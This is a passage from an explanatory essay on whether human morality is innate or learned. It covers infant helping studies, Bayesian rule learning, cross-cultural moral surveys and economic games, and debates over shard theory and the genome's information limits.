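Eighteen babies watched two short animations of plain grey balls, which played side by side on a loop for up to a minute at a time. In both, a ball tried twice to get up a slope and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other. Over two showings, the babies looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. Another 18 babies saw a control version in which the pushed ball never moved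 by itself, so it made no attempt to climb that the other ball could help or hinder. Only 6 of them looked longer at the upward push.

The researchers got the same split, 14 of 18, in two other experiments. One used a simpler contrast, in which a ball approached or avoided another, and 8 of 18 babies in its control group looked longer at the approach. The other repeated the helping experiment with new babies but had no control group, because the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns.

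The controls count against the simplest explanation, that newborns like to watch things go up. But during the first minute of the control for helping, babies looked longer at the downward push, a preference that can't have been about hindering. The samples are also small. A split of at least 14 to 4 in either direction would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, and a split of at least 13 to 5 nearly 10 percent of the time, so a single baby separates a significant count from a nonsignificant one. The average looking times are stronger evidence than the counts, and three similar results are stronger evidence than one. But the hill experiment also looked convincing until many other laboratories tried it, and nobody outside this team seems to have repeated the newborn study yet.

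If both results are right, babies attend more to helping at five days old but don't choose helpers at six to ten months. Looking and reaching may therefore measure different things.

### Looking, reaching and judging

Looking measures attention, and babies may attend to something for many reasons. Geraci's team took longer looking as a sign of preference, while other researchers take it as a sign of surprise. Preference can make sense when babies have two films to choose between, and surprise when they see one event at a time after learning what to expect. But a newborn might also look longer at helping without approving of it, because helping is easier to follow or because two balls moving the same way hold its attention.

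Reaching is closer to a choice, but a baby who reaches for the helper has not necessarily judged that helping is good. She may want a companion who looks useful or friendly, as an adult might want to sit next to the funniest person at dinner. A moral evaluation is a judgment of what someone did, and it should stay the same when different people do the same thing or have it done to them.

Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, tested part of this with babies of 14 and 15 months, 52 in each of four experiments. The babies first watched one character help a yellow ball push a boulder uphill, and another push it back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the yellow ball's path, and one of the two characters moved it away. The babies looked longer when this was the character that had pushed the boulder down (20.9 seconds,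 against 17.2 for the helper), as if surprised. When a stranger was behind the wall instead of the yellow ball, they looked for about the same time whichever character moved the wall (19.4 and 19.6 seconds).

So the babies seem to have concluded that the helper cared about the yellow ball, not that it was kind. In another experiment the helper put B's needs before A's and C's before B's, and the researchers tested whether babies would infer that it cared more about C than about A. The researchers take the results as a whole to show that babies infer both whether a caring relationship exists and how strong it is. In one of the four experiments, however, the helper could choose between its old partner and a newcomer, and the babies showed no sign of expecting it to choose the old partner. Woo and colleagues also cite several studies in which infants did expect characters to treat newcomers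 as they had treated others, so whether babies see kindness as a trait is still open.

Understanding who cares about whom would give a child valuable moral background, because much of ordinary morality concerns what people owe to friends, children and those they have made promises to. But the child would still have much to learn before recognizing that a stranger's suffering matters too.

Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns' response may be social rather than moral, since the babies might simply favour agents who move in line with one another. They also suggest that the visual system may distinguish helping from hindering much as it picks out faces, so a five-day-old would not need to reason about goals. Such an inborn bias could still affect moral learning by directing a baby's attention to kind behaviour thousands of times before she could talk about it.

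### The argument for a moral grammar

The main argument for moral nativism concerns what older children and adults know and how they could have come to know it, so it doesn't depend on any of these experiments. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) is an early statement of the research programme, which borrows its method from Chomsky's linguistics. Its central thesis, as Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) put it, is that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces moral judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. On this view, people can recognise that an act is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, much as native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical.

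The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this too would kill one and save five, and few can explain why the cases differ. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, suggests that people judge such cases by unconsciously applying two legal rules. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly touching someone harmfully without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which allows a harmful side effect if the good achieved is great enough and the harm isn't the means to it. Pushing the man uses battery as a means, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect.

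Mikhail first argues that people can judge any number of cases they have never encountered, so their minds must contain something like a system of rules and concepts, not a list of answers. Many empiricists could agree with that. He then argues from the poverty of the moral stimulus that children's experience is too limited to have taught them the system.

Children come to treat many rules as forbidding them to do something without requiring them to stop others from doing it. "Keep your promises", for example, forbids me to break mine but doesn't normally require me to stop other people from breaking theirs. Parents seldom explain this distinction between doing and allowing. They say "don't hit your brother" and scold a child who does. What the child has heard and seen also fits a broader rule against letting anyone come to blows. If she and other children nevertheless settle on the narrower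 rule, something in them must have favoured it.

The argument so far is hard to resist but fairly weak, since every learner has to go beyond the cases it has met. Nativists must also claim that what children contribute is specifically moral, such as an inborn principle about acts and omissions. That claim depends on whether a learner with only general abilities could arrive at the same rule from the same evidence. Mikhail describes the evidence for an innate moral faculty as inconclusive, but says it offers at least modest support.

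### Learning a rule from three examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that general abilities are enough to learn distinctions like this one. Their account uses Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns probabilities to several hypotheses and raises or lowers each one according to how well the hypothesis predicts what happens. The important part is the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit all the examples, the one that covers the fewest possibilities gains the most probability. The principle also helps explain how people learn words. Someone who hears a foreign word used for three dalmatians will guess that it means "dalmatian" rather than "dog", because three dogs picked at random are unlikely to all be dalmatians.

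Suppose a girl staying with her grandmother wants to know the house rule about mess and has two candidates in mind. The narrow rule forbids making a mess and covers 5 kinds of act: spilling juice, bringing in mud, scattering blocks, drawing on the table and emptying out a plant pot. The wide rule also forbids leaving a mess that someone else has made. This adds one act for each kind of mess, so the wide rule covers 10 kinds of act.

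She then sees her cousins get into trouble three times, for spilling juice, for bringing in mud and for drawing on the table. All three fit both rules. But if every kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the narrow rule gives each example a probability of 1/5, and the wide rule gives it 1/10. For all three together the probabilities are 1/125 and 1/1,000. In general:

odds after the examples = odds before × (size of wide rule ÷ size of narrow rule)ⁿ

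where n is the number of examples and the odds are those of the narrow rule against the wide one. Here the evidence favours the narrow rule by (10/5)³, or 8 to 1. If she began with no preference, she should now be about 89 percent sure that only making a mess is forbidden. If she began by thinking the wide rule four times as likely, she should still favour the narrow one by 2 to 1. Nobody has told her that the grandmother distinguishes doing from allowing. She infers it from the absence of any scolding for walking past a mess, which would be a surprising coincidence under the wide rule.

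The result depends on how the examples arise. Suppose the grandmother wants everyone to clean up but only notices children making a mess. Then every scolding would be for making a mess, even under the wide rule. Each example would have a probability of 1/5 under both rules, so the girl would learn nothing about which is right. Adults probably notice what a child does more readily than what she fails to do, so real scoldings may be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

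The strength of the evidence also depends on how the learner divides acts into kinds. If she treats walking away from a mess as a single kind, the wide rule covers 6 kinds instead of 10, and three examples favour the narrow rule by only (6/5)³, or about 1.7 to 1.

The experiments by Nichols and his co-authors suggest that people do draw narrow conclusions. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, reports that participants learned an unfamiliar rule from examples in which someone's action caused a certain outcome. When they then judged new cases, they counted other acts with similar outcomes as violations, but not cases in which someone merely failed to prevent the outcome. The post's explanation is that a person learning a new concept does best not to stretch it too far.

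A single example was enough to convince participants that a rule was about acts, which the arithmetic doesn't fully explain. In the grandmother's house, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, which is weak evidence. So participants must have been inclined to expect a rule about acts before they saw any evidence, and a nativist could say that this inclination is innate.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose instead that people learn this bias. Most of the rules people meet are about acts, and this leads them to form an overhypothesis, which is a belief about what rules in general are like. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will treat a single blue marble from a new bag as good evidence that the rest are blue. In the same way, a child might need several examples to learn each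 of her first few rules but only one to learn her twentieth. If this is right, a child brought up mainly on rules against letting things happen should come to expect more rules of that sort.

In the book *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the approach to other features of morality, including a principle of liberty, under which whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. A child whose parents keep listing only the things she mustn't do can reasonably guess that everything else is allowed.

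The approach has made less progress with more complicated rules. Children eventually understand self-defence, honest mistakes, duress, carelessness and perhaps double effect. To apply these ideas, they must compare what someone did with what she could have done, and consider what she knew at the time. The experiments show that people can learn from examples that a rule concerns acts, but not that they could learn all this in the same way. The participants were also adults who had spent years following rules. The inference comes easily to people with a moral education, but a child may not be able to use it to get one.

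### What the rule learner starts with

The girl in the example had two rules in mind before any of her cousins got into trouble. A learner that had never thought of the narrow rule could not have come to favour it. Having many candidate rules is not enough either, because the size principle favours small ones too strongly. A rule that forbids only spilling juice, bringing in mud and drawing on the table covers 3 kinds of act and fits the evidence perfectly. The size principle favours it over the narrow rule, which covers 5 kinds, by (5/3)³, or about 4.6 to 1. Nobody would seriously consider this rule, because it just lists what has already happened, and a child who adopted it would learn nothing about blocks or plant pots. The learner also needs a prior preference for natural-looking rules that is strong enough to outweigh this advantage.

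What looks natural to people might come from general habits of thought, such as a preference for simple categories, or from something more specifically moral. The statistics can't show which. The set of candidate rules must at least be broad, since children in different societies come to follow different rules.

The learner also needs to understand what it sees. It has to know who caused what to distinguish making a mess from leaving one, and what someone was trying to do to distinguish an accident from mischief. It also needs some idea of harm to understand rules against hurting people. The infant studies suggest that babies understand goals early. Their reported preference for deliberate over accidental helpers would fit this well, but it comes from the same literature that has proved hard to replicate. Understanding goals is useful for hunting, play and conversation as well as for morality,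 so even if it is entirely innate, it isn't the kind of specifically moral capacity that nativists have in mind.

All this counts as moral background. If empiricists are right about Nichols's learner, it needs no moral principles at the start, but that doesn't mean it needs little background. A designer building such a learner from scratch would have to supply the candidate rules, a way of ranking them, and enough understanding of people to describe what they do.

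The grandmother's scoldings don't by themselves give the girl a reason to obey. She could be 89 percent sure of the rule and have no interest in following it. Most children have reasons to obey because they dislike being scolded and care what their parents think. Some of their concern for other people may also come very early. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which newborns became more distressed by another newborn's crying than by their own, and in which babies who showed concern for others in distress from three months of age were more helpful later on. An innate drive of that sort isn't a moral principle, and a child can't learn rules about promises or mess from it. But without it, or a substitute such as the fear of punishment, she might learn every rule in the house without following any of them.

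## What varies and what is shared across societies

If all children start with the same moral dispositions, these should affect moral judgements in every society, whatever else people learn there. Comparing societies is another way to look for the shared part of morality, which twin studies can't detect. The comparison can't prove that anything is innate, because people everywhere raise children, share food and settle quarrels, and they might learn similar rules from doing so. But a machine that has to predict human judgements can use what people have in common, whether it is innate or learned.

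Societies can agree about morality at three levels. In Ross's case, two societies share a topic of concern if both care about promises. They share a principle if, for example, both hold that breaking a promise on purpose is worse than breaking it by accident. They share weights if they also agree on how much good a person must do to justify breaking one. Suppose one society gives keeping a promise to a friend a weight of 3 and helping an injured stranger a weight of 5, while another gives them 5 and 3. Both care about promises and about strangers, but they reach opposite verdicts when a person can't do both.

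### Seven topics in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

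The researchers used an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies by people who have lived in them. From a sample of 60 societies, chosen to represent all the world's major regions, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. In these they found 962 signs that people considered one of the seven behaviours good or bad. In 961 of them, people considered the behaviour good. The exception was a report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who stole openly, because it showed they weren't afraid of the owner. However, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

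Respect for property appeared in 90 percent of the societies, helping relatives in 78 percent, helping one's group in 73 percent and reciprocity in 72 percent. Respect for superiors appeared in 58 percent, bravery in 53 percent and fair division in only 15 percent. The low figures don't show that the other societies lacked these values, because researchers found more of the seven values in societies that ethnographers had written more about. They also counted fair division only where it settled or prevented a dispute, so general praise for sharing didn't qualify.

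The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Such phrases already sound approving, and a society that disapproved of favouring relatives would probably have called it something else, such as nepotism. The theory is also compatible with people condemning cooperation that harms a larger cooperative effort, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom wondered what would falsify the theory. He also pointed out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which are hard to explain as rules of cooperation. Still, if many societies thought it wrong to help relatives or return favours, some sign of it would probably have appeared in so much text.

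Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to another 196 societies in the archive, for a total of 256, by counting words with a computer. They listed words and phrases associated with honouring or violating each of the seven values, expanded the lists with a database of related English words, and removed bad suggestions by hand, such as words related to "member" in the sense of a body part. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of obtaining food. Counting words is cruder than reading the texts, because an ethnographer who writes a lot about loyalty may be describing a society that worries about the lack of it.

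Both studies are about which things people care about morally. Curry and colleagues say they couldn't measure how strongly people held each value or what they did when values conflicted. Their impression was that priorities differed. Some societies put family before the group and others put the group first. The duty of revenge was overwhelming in one place, but elsewhere the wish to keep the group together outweighed it. In the theory, promise-keeping counts as a form of reciprocity, so a learner could expect people almost anywhere to care about Ross's promise. It couldn't tell from either study whether they would put helping the accident victims ahead of keeping that promise.

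### Intentions and excuses

Many people in Western countries think it is obvious that deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether 322 people in ten societies shared this view. Eight were small-scale societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia and villagers on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

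Each participant heard four short stories about someone who hit another person, took someone's bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person did it on purpose, and in others by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for their own. Other versions did not state the intention but gave the person a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

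Overall, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of receiving a rating one point more severe. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo, which fell just short of statistical significance. Intentions made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant difference overall among the Himba and the Yasawans.

The researchers' statistical model also estimates how much societies typically differ. On a logarithmic scale, the average effect of intention is 1.62 and the standard deviation between societies is 0.51. Intention would therefore multiply the odds by about 5 (e^1.62) in an average society, about 3 (e^(1.62 − 0.51)) in a society one standard deviation below the average, and about 8.4 (e^(1.62 + 0.51)) in a society one standard deviation above it. So most societies judge an act to be worse when it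 is intentional, but they differ in how much worse.

Barrett and colleagues also asked about excuses for hitting someone. In almost every society, people were much more lenient if the hitter acted in self-defence or had to get past the other person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa accepted insanity and honest mistakes as good excuses, but people on Yasawa did not accept them at all. No society excused someone who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that toughening people up is praiseworthy.

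The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the method in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture. He doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" have similar enough meanings in every culture for researchers to compare the ratings as numbers. The Yasawans had rated all four kinds of act about equally, near the middle of the scale, but they may have thought that pointing to the middle was the proper way to answer. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas almost everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, and other research suggests that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

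Barrett conceded that differences in interpretation might explain some, much or even all of the variation, and said the team had chosen to compare many societies rather than understand each one in depth. The Yasawans may care less about intentions, or they may only have understood the task differently. But they can't have been pointing to the middle of the scale out of politeness throughout, because they did treat self-defence and necessity as excuses. There is good evidence that reasons for acting affect moral judgement everywhere, but weaker evidence that any particular society ignores intentions.

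The principle that harm matters less when it is remote also seems widespread. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) studied this with similar stories. According to Prosocial World's summary, people judged harms less severely, though still as wrong, if they happened far away or long ago or if a local authority approved of them. Urban Americans showed this tendency at least as much as people in several small-scale societies. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports roughly equal levels in Seoul and Los Angeles, although Koreans were more likely to blame the situation for what someone did and Americans to blame the person's character. A machine that judged distant harms as severely as nearby ones would therefore depart from ordinary judgement in many places, whatever the philosophical merits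 of doing so.

### One ranking, many rates

Answers to trolley dilemmas show both agreement and disagreement across societies. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed responses from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Besides the side track and the footbridge, visitors saw a third case, Loop, in which someone can divert the trolley onto a different track, where one worker's body stops it from going on to kill the other five. Nobody has to push anyone, but the death is arguably a means of saving the five, as it is on the footbridge.

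Averaged over countries, 81 percent of people would sacrifice one person in the ordinary side-track case, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent on the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the rates varied. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice someone than people in the United States. But comparing only these three countries exaggerates the difference between East and West, because Americans were among the most willing in the West and the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing in the East.

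A simple model would produce this pattern. Suppose people accept a sacrifice when the value they place on saving four extra lives exceeds their objection to the way of doing it. If that objection is weakest for the side track and strongest for the footbridge in every country, the ranking will be the same everywhere. Acceptance rates will still differ if people in some countries object more strongly or put less value on the extra lives. The answers alone can't show which of these explains the difference, but in either case people in different countries share the principle and weigh its parts differently.

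Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice where they can easily make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations across countries were 0.67 for the side track dilemma, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. One possible reason is that people tend to distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, and losing friends matters more where it is hard to find new ones. If so, some of the variation may be in what people dare to say, though fear of losing friends could also change what they think.

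The participants had chosen to visit the website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the rates don't describe whole populations. But other samples have shown the same ranking. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, another team found a stronger preference for sacrifice in the side-track case than in the footbridge case in all 45 countries it studied. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* compares Russians with people in Western countries, and men and women of different ages. All these groups thought harming someone was worse as a means than as a side effect, by acting than by failing to act, and with physical contact than without it.

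Small-scale societies don't all depart from Western rates of accepting sacrifice for the greater good in the same direction. People in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good, whereas *Small-scale utilitarianism* describes high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua. A learner couldn't safely predict either group's answers just from knowing it was small and rural.

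### Dividing money

Economic games show what people do when a decision costs them money, which is closer to moral motivation than what they say about stories and dilemmas. In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another (the responder). If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; if not, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who wanted only money and expected this would offer as little as possible.

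Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, had 564 pairs of people play this game in 15 small-scale societies. The players were anonymous to each other and played once, for at least a day's wages. Minimal offers were not common in any society, but average offers ranged from 25 to 58 percent of the money. In industrialised societies the average is usually between 40 and 50 percent. Some of the results were:

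| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | No real offers put to responders |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

Many of these results resemble everyday life. In Lamalera, whalers divide each catch carefully among the crew and the rest of the community. Successful Aché hunters give up their own share of the meat and avoid seeming to boast. The Hadza also share meat, but reluctantly, and a hunter may wait outside the camp until dark to sneak some home. Among the Au and the neighbouring Gnau, proposers often offered more than half and responders often refused. In these societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and the giver may demand repayment at an inconvenient time.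 To predict such a refusal, a learner would have to know what a gift means there, which it could not infer from a general principle of fairness.

The researchers didn't run the game exactly the same way everywhere. In Lamalera they used cigarettes instead of money so that it wouldn't look like gambling, and they explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to sharing meat, which may have encouraged generosity. But these differences probably don't explain most of the variation. When Henrich used the Machiguenga procedure with students in Los Angeles, the average offer was 48 percent.

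Offers also reflect more than a sense of fairness, since a proposer may be generous only because they fear a refusal. The dictator game removes this motive because the other player must accept any offer. Average gifts were still 31 percent of the stake among the Orma of Kenya, 32 percent among the Tsimane and 20 percent among the Hadza. The games mostly measure weights, or how much people will give up for others or to avoid conflict. They don't isolate a single weight, and local customs affect how players understand the game.

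### When children begin to share like local adults

If culture causes these differences, they should appear gradually as children grow up. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent stranger of about the same age. Before choosing, they watched a short video of a local adult talking about the choice. In the neutral version, the adult said both options were fine.

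After the neutral video, 54 percent of American adults shared, compared with 20 percent of the Hadza and the Shuar of Ecuador. Young children's choices didn't follow those of the adults around them. The researchers estimate that children's choices became positively related to adults' choices from about age 8, and the relationship was statistically reliable from about age 10. Each age group had different children, so this describes the average course of development, not how any one child changed.

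Culture can also affect children before age 8. House and colleagues cite earlier studies in which children under 5 already knew that different groups follow different norms, and corrected people who broke them. The change in middle childhood seems to be that children become more willing to follow a norm when it requires them to give something up.

In six of the societies, some children instead saw an adult say that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the reverse. Hearing that sharing was right multiplied the odds of sharing by more than 4, and hearing that it was wrong cut them to a little over a third. The effect developed similarly across societies, although it was reliable by age 4 in Berlin and Phoenix and only from about 6 to 8 in the other four. House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop a similar readiness to respond to norms, which leads them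 to behave differently where norms differ. A related study, *Social norms and cultural diversity* (2020), supports the same view of children's willingness to punish someone who has been selfish towards others.

House and colleagues acknowledge that the younger children in Berlin and Phoenix may have been doing what they thought an adult wanted. A single video also can't show how children acquire a lasting norm. But the results suggest that part of what people share is a way of learning, which can produce different moral views.

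### Differences within a society

A person's society reveals only a limited amount about their moral views. In the ultimatum game, group membership accounted for only about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers, and the rest was between members of the same group. Henrich and colleagues found that two features of a society explained 47 percent of the variance in groups' average offers: how much people buy and sell in markets, and how much they depend on cooperating with people outside the family. Since group membership accounted for so little of the variance in individual offers, these two features explain only about 6 percent of it. Age, sex, wealth and education didn't consistently explain the differences within groups.

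The trolley results can mislead in the same way. Suppose 40 percent of people in one country would push the man off the footbridge and 60 percent would in another country of equal size. The difference between the countries makes up only 4 percent of the total variance in answers, even though a 20-point gap sounds large. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the variance of all the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance of the two national averages is 0.1² = 0.01.

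In the model for the stories about intentions, general severity varied more between societies (variance 1.05) than between people in the same society (0.81). For the excuses, the variance was larger between people (1.6) than between societies (0.37). Both comparisons leave out unexplained variation from one answer to the next, and including it would increase the share of variance within societies.

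A larger survey shows why variation between countries and variation within them need separate treatment. Petrova (2026), in *Women globally place higher importance on moral identity than men*, reports that Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Cillian McHugh analysed answers from 46,490 adults in 67 countries. Respondents said how important it was to them to have nine traits, such as being fair, honest and kind, and to show them in public. Older people seemed to care slightly less about this across the whole sample, but within countries they cared slightly more. A system trained on the pooled data would therefore get the direction of the age difference wrong for a typical country.

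Cultural differences in that survey were generally modest, but its list of traits came from the United States and leaves out duty, loyalty and religious devotion. The survey measures how much people want to be moral in a certain sense, not what their principles are or how they weigh one value against another.

It is also unclear which group counts as someone's society. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, live together and often intermarry, yet in the ultimatum game the Achuar offered 43 percent on average and the Quichua 25 percent. The researchers paired players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders. The average offer was 40 percent in the largest Hadza camp but 27 percent in the smaller ones, although people often move between camps. Information about a country, or even a language group, may therefore be too coarse.

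### What a learner would need from a particular society

A learner could start by expecting people to care about family, group, reciprocity and property. It could also expect most people to judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm, to accept self-defence as an excuse, and to object more to pushing someone to their death than to diverting a trolley. These expectations don't have to be built in if the learner's data include them. Like the candidate rules of Nichols's rule learner, they would narrow down what a new community's judgements are likely to mean, so the learner would need fewer examples to learn the rest.

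The moral background that varies across societies includes most of what settles hard cases. A system would have to learn from each society how far an honest mistake excuses someone, whether family comes before the group, and how much of a windfall a stranger can expect. It would also need to know local practices, such as what obligations a person takes on by accepting a gift. A system whose data came mainly from a few societies, as much of the text used to train language models does, could get the shared principles right and still weigh them wrongly elsewhere.

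## How genes could shape values that people learn

Twin studies suggest that genes influence people's moral views, and comparisons of societies suggest that people everywhere care about some of the same things. But a child has to learn the ideas of a promise, a debt and a fair share from the people around her. Her genes were in place before she learned any of these ideas, so it isn't obvious how genes could make her care about such things.

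In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes uses spiders to illustrate the difficulty. Evolution could build in an alarm response to the patterns of light that a big spider casts on the retina. Feeling alarmed on hearing that there is a spider in the bed would be just as useful, but the ways of learning this share no single pattern of light or sound. A broken promise, unlike a big spider, has no typical look or sound.

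### Concepts without a fixed address

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, turned this difficulty into an argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with engineers who want a neural network to value trees. They expect it to learn what trees are during training, and they would like to reward it according to its estimate of how many trees there are. Before training, they would have to write a program that reads this estimate from the network's internal activity. They can't, because nobody knows in advance which connections will encode trees.

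Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably holds a person's picture of the world, and its fine wiring probably starts out random. If so, the concept of death forms in different cells in different people, and DNA can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death, and then makes them afraid. Nor can it specify circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner or about someone else's higher status.

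The senses are different because the cells that carry signals out of the eye, for example, sit in a predictable place. Genes could therefore connect them to a detector for cute faces, which could then trigger reward. Turner concludes that genes mostly supply fairly simple machinery, such as the brain's general layout, its ways of learning and its basic rewards, and that concern for family or fairness has to develop from these.

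One possible reply is that concepts form in predictable places relative to each other. Cells that detect edges feed cells that detect shapes, and these might feed whatever recognises people. Turner points to people blind from birth, whose brains develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet blind people care about others too. This rules out only one kind of circuit. Turner's estimate of the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought was under 4 percent at first, then 8, then 3. In October 2024 it rose to 30 percent, after researchers found a way to confine what a neural network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. Perhaps genes can influence where concepts form in a similarly rough way.

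Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, built shard theory on this argument. They hold that a person's values are many learned tendencies, or "shards", each active in certain situations, and that all grew out of simple innate rewards. Suppose a toddler gives his crying sister a toy. She stops crying and their mother hugs him. He finds both the quiet and the hug rewarding, so he becomes slightly more likely to do the same next time someone cries. After thousands of such episodes he has a settled tendency to comfort people, although none of his genes describes comforting.

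Shard theory also tries to explain why people don't simply pursue reward. Many people know that electrodes in the right part of the brain could give them intense pleasure, but almost nobody wants the operation. One supporter's explanation is that by the time people hear of it, they already value their friends and work, and these values count against it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do become addicted to fentanyl, and that a theory of human values has to explain them too.

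### Miller's objections

In 2022, Miller objected mainly that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. If everyone starts with the same few crude rewards, upbringing and culture should explain most differences in values, but twin studies mostly find that they don't. Some traits also become more heritable with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Miller thought heritability would fall with age if genes set up the reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

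Pope replied that the theory doesn't predict low heritability, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in values. Innate rewards can differ in strength from person to person, so what people learn from them will differ too. Turner had pointed out that mathematical ability is heritable, although evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for mathematics.

Byrnes explained the rise in heritability with age by imagining a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who grows up without hearing any. She won't be an authoritarian child. As an adult she'll meet more people and read more, so she'll probably come across such ideas and like them. The rewards themselves also change as the body matures, most obviously at puberty. These replies seem sufficient, since heritability doesn't show how genes have their effect.

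Miller also argued that Turner had misunderstood evolution. Genes spread if the slightly different brain they build works better, so they never need to locate anything in a finished brain. Miller thought Turner's reasoning would also imply that genes couldn't build a spine, since no mechanism scans finished spines and copies their design back into DNA.

Turner and Pope accept that evolution can favour people who avoid death, but they are asking what steps in a person's development could produce the fear of it. Unlike that fear, a spine doesn't depend on what a person has learned. Someone else in the discussion compared the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for dollar bills. Genes can contain instructions for building the circuit that makes a baby blink. Nearly every adult who uses paper money wants it, even though it is too recent for evolution to have produced a circuit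 for wanting it.

Miller thinks that animals' reliable tracking of predators, mates and kin suggests that the details of brain development don't limit evolution much. Turner replied that biologists might not notice the cases where evolution failed. For example, frogs might learn to recognise a dangerous current that gives no simple sign an innate detector could pick up. Evolution might be unable to make them dread that current, but a biologist would see only how well they avoid other dangers. If that's right, the long list of animal adaptations is weak evidence for either side.

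Brain scans show heritable structure throughout the cortex, which seems to conflict with the idea that it starts out random. Byrnes answers that only the local wiring starts out random, while the large-scale layout is innate. Similarly, an untrained image-recognition network already has layers and treats neighbouring pixels as related, but can't yet recognise a dog.

### The information budget

A different argument for learning compares the size of the genome with that of the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits to record:

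3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits

6 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 million bytes, or 750 megabytes

An adult brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Marking each one as strong or weak would take one bit per synapse, or 100 trillion bits in total, nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Recording which of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

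Genes can't specify an adult brain's synapses one by one. A genome of 6 billion bits can take at most 2^(6 billion) forms. If everything else about people's development were identical, there could be at most that many kinds of brain, out of 2^(100 trillion) possible patterns of strong and weak synapses. Any further variety has to come from something besides the genes.

A short program can have a very long output, so the genome's small size doesn't prove that people learn most of the brain's structure, although one participant in the debate over shard theory drew that conclusion. For example, the instruction "connect each neuron to its thousand nearest neighbours" fits on one line and determines 80 trillion connections.

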